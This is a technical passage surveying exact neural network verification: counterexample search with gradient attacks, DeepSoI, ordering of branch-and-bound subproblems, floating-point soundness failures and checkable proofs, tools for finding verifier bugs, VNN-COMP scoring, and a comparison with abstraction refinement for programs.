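A single counterexample is enough to prove a query SAT, but a refinement loop can take many rounds to find one because it mostly works on tightening the approximation and tests only the inputs its solver returns. A verifier can add a more deliberate search for counterexamples and remain exact by running every candidate through the real network before reporting SAT. If the extra search has a fixed budget, the proof search still finishes.

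### Gradient attacks inside an exact search

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random allowed input and repeatedly moves every coordinate by a fixed step in whichever direction raises y:

x ← clip(x + s · sign(∇y(x))).

Here s is the step size, and clip moves any coordinate outside its range to the nearest limit. After a set number of steps, the attack restarts from another random input. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses ten starts of ten steps each, with a step size of a quarter of each input's range.

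On the small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x in [−1, 1], that step size is 0.5. For the query "y exceeds 0.4", an attack from x = 0.2 alternates between 0.7 and 0.2, jumping over the peak each time. Smaller steps would prevent this, but they wouldn't help an attack that starts from a negative x, where the output is flat. With steps of 0.5 and uniformly random starting points, one start in five leads to a counterexample, so all ten starts fail about 11% of the time even though the query is SAT.

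The simplest way to use an attack is to run it once before the exact search. This quickly settles the easy SAT queries, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, it does not improve the verification that follows.

An attack can also start from a spurious counterexample. The verifier in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* runs gradient descent from the spurious solutions of its linear programs. Suppose a verifier has simplified the small network to ReLU(x), and its solver returns x = 1, where the real output is 0. With a step size of 0.1, an attack on the real network moves left and reaches x = 0.5 after five steps. The output there is 0.5, so the attack has found a genuine counterexample without refinement.

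If the query were "y exceeds 0.6", the same attack would stall around the peak and the verifier would have to refine as usual. The attack would also fail from x = −1, the other corner that bound propagation can return. But each new subproblem can give the attack a different starting point.

### Attacking the merged network

Zhao and colleagues' tool, CLEVEREST-NN, adds PGD to CEGAR-NN, the merged-network loop. Before each call to Marabou, it uses PGD to attack the merged network. If the attack finds an input whose merged output exceeds the threshold, the tool tests that input on the original network. The search ends if the counterexample is genuine. If it is spurious, the tool uses it to choose which neurons to split, then attacks the refined network.

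The tool calls Marabou only when an attack fails. The failure suggests that the merged network may now be accurate enough for a proof to succeed, but it isn't itself a proof. Marabou then either proves the property or finds a counterexample that the attack missed.

In the earlier three-neuron example with threshold 40, an attack on the fully merged network soon finds the spurious counterexample (1, 0). After the tool splits off neuron 1, the next attack fails and Marabou proves the property in one call, whereas CEGAR-NN would have called Marabou twice.

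CLEVEREST-NN also uses attacks to decide when to stop merging at the start. CEGAR-NN's careful start stops once a random sample's output exceeds the threshold, but it keeps the merge that caused this. CLEVEREST-NN generates its samples with an attack, attacks again after every merge, and undoes the last merge if any sample's output exceeds the threshold. In the example, it would merge neurons 1 and 3, try adding neuron 2, find an output above 40, and undo that last merge. The maximum output is then 30, so Marabou's first query is UNSAT.

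Zhao and colleagues tested both changes on 90 ACAS Xu queries, all UNSAT, with a three-hour limit.

| Loop | First merged network | Queries solved | Marabou calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGAR-NN | merge everything | 41 | 2.24 |
| CEGAR-NN | attack-guided | 55 | 2.49 |
| CLEVEREST-NN | merge everything | 61 | 1.09 |
| CLEVEREST-NN | attack-guided | 62 | 1.00 |

These queries have no genuine counterexamples, so the attacks helped by finding spurious ones quickly. Each query needs at least one Marabou call, because only Marabou can prove the property.

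On queries that both tools solved, CLEVEREST-NN with attack-guided merging was on average 3.75 times as fast as CEGAR-NN with full merging. The mean time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds, a factor of only about 1.7, so the 3.75 is presumably an average of the speed-ups on individual queries.

The count of 41 also excludes 28 queries on which Marabou wrongly returned UNSAT for a merged network. Attacks found the counterexamples Marabou had missed, so the loop kept refining instead of stopping with an invalid proof. Some of the extra solved queries therefore come from avoiding errors rather than from greater speed.

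The speed-up was much larger on 900 robustness queries, almost all of them SAT. CLEVEREST-NN solved 877, and CEGAR-NN with attack-guided merging solved 860. On the queries both solved, CLEVEREST-NN was 29.5 times as fast on average. It found most of the counterexamples without calling Marabou. Zhao and colleagues did not test the simpler alternative of attacking the original network once and then running CEGAR-NN, which might have given much of the same benefit on queries like these.

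These queries came from CEGAR-NN's developers and match the description of the ones for which Elboher and colleagues reported a median time of 0.026 seconds. If they are the same queries, most of those quick answers were probably counterexamples rather than proofs, so wide safety margins would not explain the speed.

### Reducing the ReLU errors to zero

The DeepSoI algorithm, which also supplies Marabou's pseudo-impact scores, looks for a genuine counterexample by reducing the errors in a relaxed solution. It minimises the sum of infeasibilities, which is min(a, a − z) summed over all ReLUs, where z is a ReLU's input and a is its relaxed output.

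Inside the triangle, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, so no error is negative, and the sum is zero only if every error is zero. This leaves two possibilities for each ReLU:

- If a = 0, then z ≤ 0, so 0 is the correct output.
- If a = z, then z ≥ 0, so z is the correct output.

When every ReLU is correct, the solution contains the values the real network computes for its input. The linear program also requires y to exceed the threshold, so the input is a genuine counterexample. Conversely, every genuine counterexample gives a solution with zero error.

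A linear program can't minimise this sum directly, because the smaller of two linear expressions is not a convex function. DeepSoI therefore chooses a phase for every ReLU (a phase pattern), which makes the sum linear. It starts with the phases in the first relaxed solution and reverses one at a time. If a reversal raises the minimum by Δ, DeepSoI keeps it with probability exp(−10Δ).

For the query "y exceeds 0.4" on the small network, suppose the solver requires an output of at least 0.45 and the linear program returns x = −0.1, with a₁ = 0.45 and a₂ = 0. Both ReLUs have negative inputs, so the first pattern makes both inactive. The algorithm then minimises a₁ + a₂ and finds a minimum of 0.45.

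Changing the first ReLU to active replaces a₁ with a₁ − x. The new minimum is 0, and the point where it occurs, x = 0.45, is a genuine counterexample. Changing the second ReLU instead would raise the minimum to 0.5, and DeepSoI would keep that change with probability exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

By default, the search stops after two rejected changes. Marabou then splits a ReLU and runs DeepSoI on each case. Without the splits, the random search could prove UNSAT only by trying every pattern, so the splits make the method practical as an exact verifier.

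Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries about networks for digits, photographs, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing, with a one-hour limit. Using the same splitting rule, Marabou solved 463 queries with ordinary linear programs and 711 with DeepSoI. Choosing splits by pseudo-impact raised the DeepSoI total to 730. Gurobi solved 673 of the queries as mixed-integer programs.

ERAN, another exact verifier, solved 663 queries overall. It solved more queries than DeepSoI when the time limit was under 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer on each subproblem. When each tool ran with two threads, most of DeepSoI's advantage over ERAN came from SAT queries, and each tool solved a few UNSAT queries that the other did not.

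Wu and colleagues also varied how many rejected changes the search allows, using 360 queries and a fixed splitting order. Raising this limit from one to six increased the number of SAT queries solved from 192 to 207 and reduced the number of UNSAT queries solved from 91 to 89. On the UNSAT queries that every setting solved, the average time was 98 seconds with a limit of one and 188 seconds with a limit of six. It was lowest, at 84 seconds, with a limit of three, which they attribute to reusing bounds that the solver derives during the search.

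They also checked whether DeepSoI could find counterexamples that a strong attack had missed. They ran AutoAttack, a set of several attacks, on 120 MNIST cases to look for the smallest pixel change that altered the network's answer. They then searched for smaller changes with DeepSoI, reducing the limit by 2% at a time. DeepSoI found a smaller change in 53.3% of cases, with an average reduction of 26.3%.

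### Why the order of subproblems matters

Branch and bound can also reach a counterexample sooner by choosing which subproblem to examine next. This choice is separate from the choice of ReLU to split.

Suppose every branch needs 20 splits, which gives about 2.1 million subproblems. If the query is UNSAT, the verifier must examine all of them, whatever the order, because any it skipped might contain a counterexample. If the query is SAT and a counterexample appears only at the bottom of one branch, a verifier that goes straight there examines 41 subproblems, the original and two for each split. A breadth-first search, which finishes each level before starting the next, examines over a million subproblems before it reaches the bottom level.

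Exploring subproblems in a good order can greatly shorten the search for a counterexample, but it can't shorten a proof if the tree stays the same. A solver that learns clauses is an exception, because a contradiction it finds early can rule out subproblems elsewhere in the tree.

### Scoring the subproblems

Two related tools estimate which subproblem is most likely to contain a counterexample. ABONN comes from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, and Oliva from Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both use the same score. If U is the upper bound on y in a subproblem and c is the threshold, the score is

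λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · (U − c)/M.

The depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and M is the largest value of U − c. A subproblem scores −∞ if the verifier has proved it safe and +∞ if it has a genuine counterexample. Both tools set λ to 0.5.

A high bound suggests the real output may be high too. A deeper subproblem has fewer relaxed ReLUs, so if its bound is still above c, relaxation error is less likely to be the reason.

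With these settings, however, depth hardly affects the order. The CIFAR-10 network Deep has 6,756 ReLUs, so 20 splits add only about 0.0015 to the score, while the bound can add as much as 0.5. The score therefore mostly favours the subproblem with the worst bound, as Bunel and colleagues' 2017 verifiers already did. Both Fukuda and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compare their tools mainly with a breadth-first search.

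Greedy Oliva always splits the subproblem with the highest score. This can keep it in the wrong part of the tree if the bounds there are loose, so ABONN and a second version of Oliva sometimes choose a lower-scoring branch.

ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising branches against neglected ones. At each fork, it takes the branch with the larger value of

R + 0.2 · √(2 ln N / n),

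where R is the highest score in that branch, n is the number of subproblems in the branch so far, and N is the number in the whole subtree below and including the fork. If one branch has 91 subproblems and the other has 9, the smaller one gets an advantage of about 0.14. ABONN therefore explores it next unless its best score is lower by more than that.

The second version of Oliva uses simulated annealing, which makes more random choices early in the search. At each fork, with probability exp(−gap/T), it picks a branch by a fair coin toss. Otherwise, it takes the better one. Here, gap is the difference between the two branches' best scores, and the temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. If the gap is 0.1, the chance of taking the worse branch is about 45% at first and 6.5% after 300 rounds.

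### Large gains on SAT queries, few on UNSAT

Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions of Oliva with a breadth-first search that used the same bounds and splitting rule. They chose 690 robustness queries that needed at least one split and allowed 1,000 seconds per query. The table shows how many queries each method solved.

| Network | Queries | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
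|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 | 112 |

Greedy Oliva solved 539 queries overall, the annealing version solved 510, and breadth-first search solved 276. ABONN showed a similar pattern on its own set of 552 queries. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, it solved 248 of 336 queries, while breadth-first search solved 76. On the two MNIST networks, it solved 149 and breadth-first search solved 154.

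Neither group gives separate counts of SAT and UNSAT answers, but both compare running times for the two:

| Tool and network | SAT queries | UNSAT queries |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 Base | median about 2.5 times as fast (greedy) | about the same |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 Deep | median about 3 times as fast | about the same |
| ABONN, MNIST, 2 layers | less spread in running times | about the same |
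| ABONN, CIFAR-10 Deep | clearly faster | also faster |

The gain on UNSAT queries in the last entry is surprising. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that exploring the tree in a different order led to better choices of which ReLU to split. But in their algorithm, the splitting rule depends only on the splits already made on the current branch, so every order should produce the same tree. Either the gain must have another cause, or the rule uses information that their description leaves out.

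A different order can also make the search slower. Across all the networks, greedy Oliva had a median speed-up of 2.2 and a maximum of 81, but on one MNIST query it was roughly 50 times slower than breadth-first search. This could happen if breadth-first search found a counterexample early while Oliva was exploring a branch with looser bounds.

One advantage of annealing is that each run explores the tree differently. On 34 SAT queries, repeated runs found counterexamples in many cases where ABONN had timed out. But several runs use several times as much computation. On one query, ABONN still found nothing when Zhang and colleagues let it run past 1,000 seconds, while repeated runs of Oliva succeeded.

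The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative, because α,β-CROWN is designed to use a GPU, and Zhang and colleagues ran every tool on an eight-core processor and mention no GPU. They also describe no gradient attack in Oliva or the breadth-first baseline. PGD, a gradient attack, might have found some of Oliva's counterexamples in only seconds, without searching the tree.

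## How far the answers can be trusted

An exact method decides a query about an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The verifier and the deployed network both compute with rounded numbers, and they usually round in different places. An answer can therefore be wrong about the ideal network because of rounding errors in the verifier, or correct for the ideal network but wrong about the deployed one.

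A SAT answer is still easy to check by running the counterexample through the deployed code on its target hardware, but an UNSAT answer can't be tested this way because it comes with no counterexample.

### How rounding changes an answer

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a network ends in the neuron

y = ReLU(1000a − 1000b + 4),

where a equals the input x, between 0 and 1, and b always equals 1. With real numbers, y is 4 at x = 1, so the query "y exceeds 3" is SAT. On this computer, the result depends on when it adds the bias.

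| When it adds the 4 | Steps at x = 1 | y |
|---|---|---|
| last | 1000 − 1000 = 0, then 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| before subtracting | 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, then 1000 − 1000 = 0 | 0 |

If the solver adds the bias early, it computes y = 0 for every allowed x and returns UNSAT, although x = 1 breaks the property in deployed code that adds the bias last. If the solver adds the bias last and the deployed code adds it early, the solver returns x = 1 as a counterexample, but the deployed network outputs 0 there. Running the deployed network on x = 1 reveals this second error, but there is no similar check for the false UNSAT result.

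Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the same effect needs larger numbers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a small network with one neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1. If ω is large enough and the 1 isn't added last, rounding removes the 1. They tested the network on MIPVerify, an exact verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, with ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰ and 500 settings of another weight. The correct answer was always SAT, but MIPVerify returned UNSAT every time with each of three solvers.

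A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, but it can be spread over 20 or 50 extra layers, where the typical weight is only about 6.5 or 2.1. MIPVerify still returned UNSAT for every ω above 2⁵⁴, and for at least 92% of the networks at 2⁵⁴. The same construction was used to hide a backdoor in a classifier for handwritten digits, and the verifier missed it completely. A top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 triggers the backdoor, and that pixel is 0 in every MNIST image.

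Zombori and colleagues propose perturbing the weights very slightly, which defeats this attack because the two large terms no longer cancel. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

Better arithmetic in the verifier would correct these answers, but only for the ideal network. Link's star-set method, for example, stores every number as an exact fraction. Suppose such a verifier checks whether 4 − y can exceed 3 in the three-digit example, with x fixed at 1. The ideal value of 4 − y is 0, so UNSAT is correct for the ideal network, but deployed code that adds the bias early gets 4, which exceeds 3.

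### Errors in ordinary trained networks

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 and looked for images that MIPVerify had wrongly declared safe. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just proves that small pixel changes can't alter its label. Darkening it by a further factor of less than 10⁻⁷ makes the proof fail.
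2. Use MIPVerify to find the changed image that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, on the scale of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and keep those that bring the deployed network closer to a mistake.

The search covered 32 images from each dataset, using each of five ways to compute the convolutional layers in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases (16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10), it found an image within the supposedly safe range that the network misclassified. The Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster on a GPU but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

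Jia and Rinard's result shows that a counterexample can be genuine in one implementation and not in another, even when both use the same weights. They darkened the images to put them right at the edge of safety, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's ordinary proofs are wrong.

The problem is worst for exact verifiers, which can prove a property that holds with almost no margin. Loose linear bounds give some protection. CROWN, which relies on them, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. A coarse merged network gives similar protection. In the earlier three-neuron example, the merged output is at most 33 and the threshold is 40, so a small rounding error wouldn't change the answer.

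This protection disappears if an attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one in which a ReLU's largest possible input is exactly 0, so the ReLU always outputs 0 in exact arithmetic. The network chooses the label by comparing this output with 10⁻⁷. CROWN proves that the ReLU is never active and that the label never changes. In the deployed network, rounding can push the ReLU's output above 10⁻⁷. Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed the label in all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ at the end makes them look like those of a normal classifier.

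### What would make the answers reliable

Jia and Rinard point out that adding a safety margin guarantees nothing, because some networks amplify rounding errors and an attacker can choose by how much. For example, a user could prove robustness for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and rely on it only up to 0.09999, but the result could still be wrong.

For the answers to be fully trustworthy, the verifier would need exact arithmetic both in the solver and when it computes the neuron bounds beforehand. The deployed network would also have to compute exactly, and no deep-learning library is known to do so.

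A more practical approach is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to widen the bounds further to cover the deployed network's rounding errors. Some verifiers based on approximate bounds already do this. The result applies only to the kind of implementation the widened bounds cover. Switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware can invalidate it.

The last option is to change the network so that rounding errors can't accumulate. Suppose every weight and every neuron value is a multiple of 0.1. Each product and each sum of products is then a multiple of 0.01. If the implementation's error is always below 0.005, rounding the sum to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact value. The verifier and the deployed code then agree on every input. But the network must be trained and verified in this restricted form, which researchers have studied much less.

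### Proofs that another program can check

An UNSAT answer is easier to trust if the verifier supplies a proof that simpler software can check. For a single linear program, the proof can be the Farkas multipliers from which PICID derives its clauses, because they combine the constraints into a contradiction.

Take the query "y exceeds 0.6" on the small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), and split on the first ReLU. In the active case, y = x − a₂, where a₂ is the second ReLU's output. The certificate is the right-hand column:

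| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x − a₂ ≥ 0.6 | the query | 1 |
| a₂ − 2x + 1 ≥ 0 | the second ReLU | ½ |
| a₂ ≥ 0 | the second ReLU | ½ |

Multiplying and adding cancels both x and a₂, which leaves 0.5 ≥ 0.6. The contradiction from the PICID example is the certificate for the inactive case.

The full proof is a tree with the split at the top and one certificate at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network, the query or the split, and that the summed inequalities are impossible to satisfy. It does no searching. If a certificate uses the sloping side of a ReLU's triangle, the proof must also justify the bounds l and u that set its slope, because wrong bounds could cut off a real counterexample.

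The solver can find the multipliers with ordinary rounded arithmetic, as long as the checker adds them up exactly. If the solver returned 0.49 and 0.51 instead of ½ and ½, the sum would be 0.02x + 0.49 ≥ 0.6, which is still impossible because x is at most 1. A bad rounding error produces a certificate that fails the check, instead of a wrong answer that goes unnoticed.

The proof-producing version of Marabou writes such trees. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proof grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, so storing it can take a lot of memory even for small networks. They add that the verifier has to turn off any shortcut that the proof format doesn't support, which slows it down.

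A checked proof removes the need to trust the solver, but it applies only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed code rounds, so its outputs can differ.

### Proofs that use a smaller network

A merged network usually has fewer neurons to split on, so its proof should be shorter. But a proof about the merged network says nothing about the original unless the merged network really is an over-approximation. Elboher and colleagues therefore propose a proof in two parts:

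- the query is UNSAT on the smaller network;
- if the query is UNSAT on the smaller network, it is UNSAT on the original.

Existing proof-producing verifiers can supply the proof about the smaller network. Elboher and colleagues add rules for proving that the smaller network over-approximates the original. Their rules are for the CORA toolbox's merging method, which accounts for the removed neurons by adding an interval to the next layer's bias.

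In one example, the method removes three hidden neurons whose values lie in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11]. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. The checker receives the original and reduced networks and confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that the interval matches this calculation. It repeats this for each layer and doesn't need to select which neurons to merge. It can also use exact arithmetic, since it does much less computation than the verifier.

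An error in the same example shows why such a check is useful. When Elboher and colleagues translate the smaller network into a query for Marabou, they give the bias interval as [−0.05, 0.45], which is their range for the whole output. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network outputs 0.2. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the remaining neurons contribute at least 0.65. With the wrong interval, the smaller network's output is at least 0.6, which excludes the true value. A proof about the smaller network therefore wouldn't carry over to the original, and the proposed check would reject it because the interval doesn't match the weights.

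The same kind of check would settle the doubt about CEGAR-NN's merge rule, because it would reject a merge in the first hidden layer that wrongly relied on the inputs being nonnegative.

The proposed loop refines the smaller network, checking it with any fast verifier, until the answer is UNSAT, and only then tries to produce both parts of the proof. If either attempt fails, it refines again. Elboher and colleagues call this work in progress and leave its implementation and evaluation for later, so nobody has yet measured how much shorter the proofs would be. Marabou already produces proof trees, but the proofs of over-approximation are only a design so far.

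### Finding bugs by comparing verifiers

Most verifiers don't produce proofs, so developers look for mistakes by comparing tools. If two verifiers disagree about a query, one of them must have returned SAT with a counterexample. Running that counterexample on the network shows which verifier is wrong.

To help developers find out why a verifier is wrong about a network with hundreds of neurons, *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) shrinks the network while keeping the error. It takes one layer at a time and holds each ReLU in the phase it has on the counterexample, which makes the layer linear so that it can be combined with the next one. It can also merge two neurons by averaging their incoming weights. After each change, it runs the verifiers again and keeps the change only if they still disagree or the faulty verifier still returns an invalid counterexample.

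These merges don't have to over-approximate anything, because the smaller network only needs to trigger the bug. As the network shrinks, the faulty verifier could start to give the right answer and the other one the wrong answer. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference verifiers to guard against it.

DelBugV was tested on 13 disagreements from the 2021 verification competition, involving Marabou, nnenum, NNV and NeuralVerification.jl. Eleven of the queries were about ACAS Xu networks. On average, DelBugV removed 96.8% of the neurons, leaving at most 13 neurons in each network.

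In six of the 13 cases, shrinking the network left only an input layer and an output layer. Such a network has no ReLUs, so verifying it requires no relaxation or case splits, yet a verifier still got the answer wrong. Unless the shrinking introduced a new error, these bugs must have been in more basic parts of the tools, such as reading the query or solving a linear program.

Comparing verifiers can't reveal a mistake that they all make, or a wrong UNSAT on a query that only one of them can solve. A tester can avoid both problems by building a network with a known counterexample, because any UNSAT answer is then wrong, whatever the other tools return. The counterexample has to be hard for gradient attacks to find. Otherwise, a verifier that starts with an attack will return SAT immediately, and the test won't reach the part of the tool that produces proofs. The network that Zombori and colleagues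 built is a test of this kind, aimed at rounding errors.

### How the competition scores answers

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the largest regular comparison of verifiers. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, set out the scoring, which stayed the same in 2025:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| correct SAT or UNSAT | 10 |
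| incorrect | −150 |
| timeout, error or "unknown" | 0 |

A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct answers earn. Tools must finish within the time limit but get no bonus for speed. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scaled scores. They run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the teams fix their settings before they see the final queries.

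The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. When tools disagree, a SAT answer counts as correct only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample. To check a counterexample, the organisers run its input through onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks.

Teams were also supposed to supply the network's output for each counterexample. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from what onnxruntime computed. Since the rules didn't clearly cover such cases, the organisers ignored the supplied outputs and judged only the inputs.

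The competition's rules make a false SAT answer easy to catch. A false UNSAT answer loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise it apparently earns 10 points, like a correct answer. The organisers don't ask for proofs of UNSAT answers. In 2025, the NNV team even included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, for networks too large for its other methods.

Cross-checking catches some errors. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou gave unsound answers on a benchmark of vision transformers, which aren't piecewise linear. Marabou had passed these queries to Gurobi, which can report that no solution exists even where counterexamples are expected. The Marabou team was still working on the problem when Brix and colleagues published the results.

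### Results in 2024 and 2025

Eight tools took part in 2024. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The table combines the final places for 2024 with those reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Tool | Main method | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | branch and bound with linear bound propagation | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 2 | 3 |
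| Marabou | relaxation with case splits | 3 | – |
| nnenum | star sets | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | star sets | 5 | 5 |
| NeVer2 | star sets with ReLU splits | 6 | – |
| CORA | zonotopes, with input shrinking and splits in 2025 | 7 | 4 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with approximate bounds | 8 | 2 |

SobolBox, a newcomer, came seventh in 2025. Under an alternative scoring scheme that year, NNV and nnenum would have swapped places.

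Tools using branch and bound with fast approximate bounds won in both years, and the tools based mainly on star sets finished fourth or lower. These rankings don't isolate the effect of the method, because the total score also rewards tools that can handle many kinds of networks. α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark in both years, while NeVer2 entered only four in 2024. Hardware also differed, since each team could choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a GPU, and nnenum ran without a GPU.

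NeuralSAT's rise from eighth to second in one year is another reason to be cautious about a single ranking. A few penalties can cancel the points from many correct answers, and the benchmarks and competitors change each year. CORA also rose, from seventh in 2024 to fourth in 2025, after its team added the step that uses the unsafe outputs to shrink the input set, but two of the tools ahead of it in 2024 did not compete in 2025.

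α,β-CROWN introduced a related step in 2025, called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a subproblem already shown to be safe and tightens the neuron bounds. According to its team, this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying that certain neural controllers are stable. So the winning tool now also refines its sets of inputs, although no spurious counterexample guides the step.

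Among the other entrants, NeVer2 came closest to the refinement loop. It checks whether its approximation overlaps the unsafe outputs, looks for a genuine counterexample, and splits an unstable ReLU if it finds none. But it chooses the ReLU by its layer or the area of its relaxation, not from a counterexample. NNV first tries random inputs, then runs increasingly precise analyses in a fixed order.

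The competition rankings are weak evidence of how well a tool handles rounding errors. PyRAT, which came second and third, uses approximations that its developers say account for floating-point errors. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The competition does not score protection against rounding errors separately, so a tool that has it benefits only if a competitor makes an error that somebody detects.

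*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, where the results were to be presented.

No merged-network loop entered the competition in 2024 or 2025. CEGAR-NN, NARv and CLEVEREST-NN were absent, and the CORA team's descriptions of its entries mention no neuron merging. The evidence for these loops therefore comes from their developers' experiments, which mostly compare them with Marabou or with each other. Marabou came third in 2024, and none of the merging experiments used either of the two tools ahead of it as a back-end verifier. A loop that makes Marabou faster may still be slower than running α,β-CROWN on the original network.

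## How this differs from abstraction refinement for programs

Clarke and colleagues designed CEGAR for systems that move from state to state, where an error is a bad state at the end of a path. A feedforward network computes its output from its input in a single pass. The CEGAR loop is the same for both, but most of its steps work differently.

### Grouping a program's states

Jhala and McMillan (2006), in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, discuss this short program:

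```
x = i; y = j;
while (x != 0) { x = x - 1; y = y - 1; }
if (i == j) assert(y == 0);
```

The assertion would fail if i = j but y wasn't 0 after the loop. This can't happen, because when i = j, x and y start equal and stay equal as the loop decreases them. But if the variables can be whole numbers of any size, a verifier can't try every starting value.

Predicate abstraction replaces the values of a program's variables with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about them, called predicates. States with the same answers form one group, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ groups. The verifier connects group A to group B if the program can move from some state in A to some state in B. Every real execution therefore follows a path through the groups, so the abstraction over-approximates the program's behavior.

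For the program above, the predicates i = j and x = y are enough. When the program first reaches the loop, either both are true or both are false. Each pass lowers x and y by the same amount, so neither predicate's truth value changes. The assertion fails only if i = j, x = 0 and y ≠ 0, which requires i = j to be true and x = y false. No path reaches that group of states, so the assertion holds however many times the loop runs.

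### Learning predicates from a refuted path

The verifier has to discover these predicates. It can start with none, which puts all states in one group and makes the error look reachable. Suppose it finds an abstract path that passes through the loop once before the assertion fails. To check whether real values could follow this path, it writes each step as a formula, with a new copy of a variable each time its value changes:

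- x₁ = i and y₁ = j
- x₁ ≠ 0, x₂ = x₁ − 1 and y₂ = y₁ − 1
- x₂ = 0, i = j and y₂ ≠ 0

A logic solver finds that these formulas contradict each other, so the path is spurious. The verifier can then take new predicates from the proof of contradiction by Craig interpolation, which Rümmer (2025) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*. An interpolant at a given point on the path is a formula that follows from the earlier steps, contradicts the later ones, and mentions only variables that appear in both. It therefore describes the program's state at that point but not how the program reached it.

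One possible interpolant after the first step is "x = i and y = j". After the loop pass, it could be "x = i − 1 and y = j − 1". Together with x = 0 and i = j, this gives y = 0, so the assertion can't fail. Once the verifier adds the predicates in these formulas, the path disappears from the abstraction. In Rümmer's version, which describes the whole program with a single transition formula, one such refinement removes every abstract error path of that length.

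Interpolation also works on large programs. In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) added it to the model checker Blast and verified C programs of more than 130,000 lines.

### A path or a single input

A ReLU network can be written as a program with no loops and one "if" for each ReLU. A path through that program fixes the phase of every ReLU, and a linear program can check whether any input follows that path. Most network verifiers return a single input rather than a path, and they can test that input by running the network once.

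This test takes much less computation than a solver call, but it also gives less information. In program verification, a counterexample is spurious if no execution follows its path, so refuting the path above rules it out for all values of i and j. In network verification, a counterexample is spurious if one particular input fails the test, and running the network on that input gives no information about the inputs around it.

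### When refinement never ends

The interpolant "x = i − 1 and y = j − 1" removes the path with one loop pass, but the verifier may then find a path with two passes. The interpolant for that path could be "x = i − 2 and y = j − 2", the next could contain 3, and so on. If this pattern continues, the search never finishes, even though every refinement succeeds.

Jhala and McMillan prevent this by restricting the formulas that the solver can use. For example, they allow no constant larger than k, and raise k only when the solver can't find an interpolant within the limit. Setting k = 0 rules out the formula x = i − 1, so the solver has to find something more general, such as "if i = j, then x = y", which works for any number of passes. This method is guaranteed to prove the property if some finite set of predicates is enough, but for some correct programs no such set exists.

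Network refinement doesn't have this problem because there are only finitely many ReLUs to split or neurons to restore. Termination depends on having finitely many possible refinements, not on the system being a network. Refining a smooth activation function can go on forever, as with Pulina and Tacchella's boxes. If a program has finitely many states, they can be divided into only finitely many groups, so a refinement loop that separates at least two states in every round must end.

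### Why loops need invariants

A program verifier needs an inductive invariant to cover every number of loop passes at once. This is a formula that is true when the program reaches the loop, stays true after each pass, and rules out an error at the end. "If i = j, then x = y" meets all three conditions.

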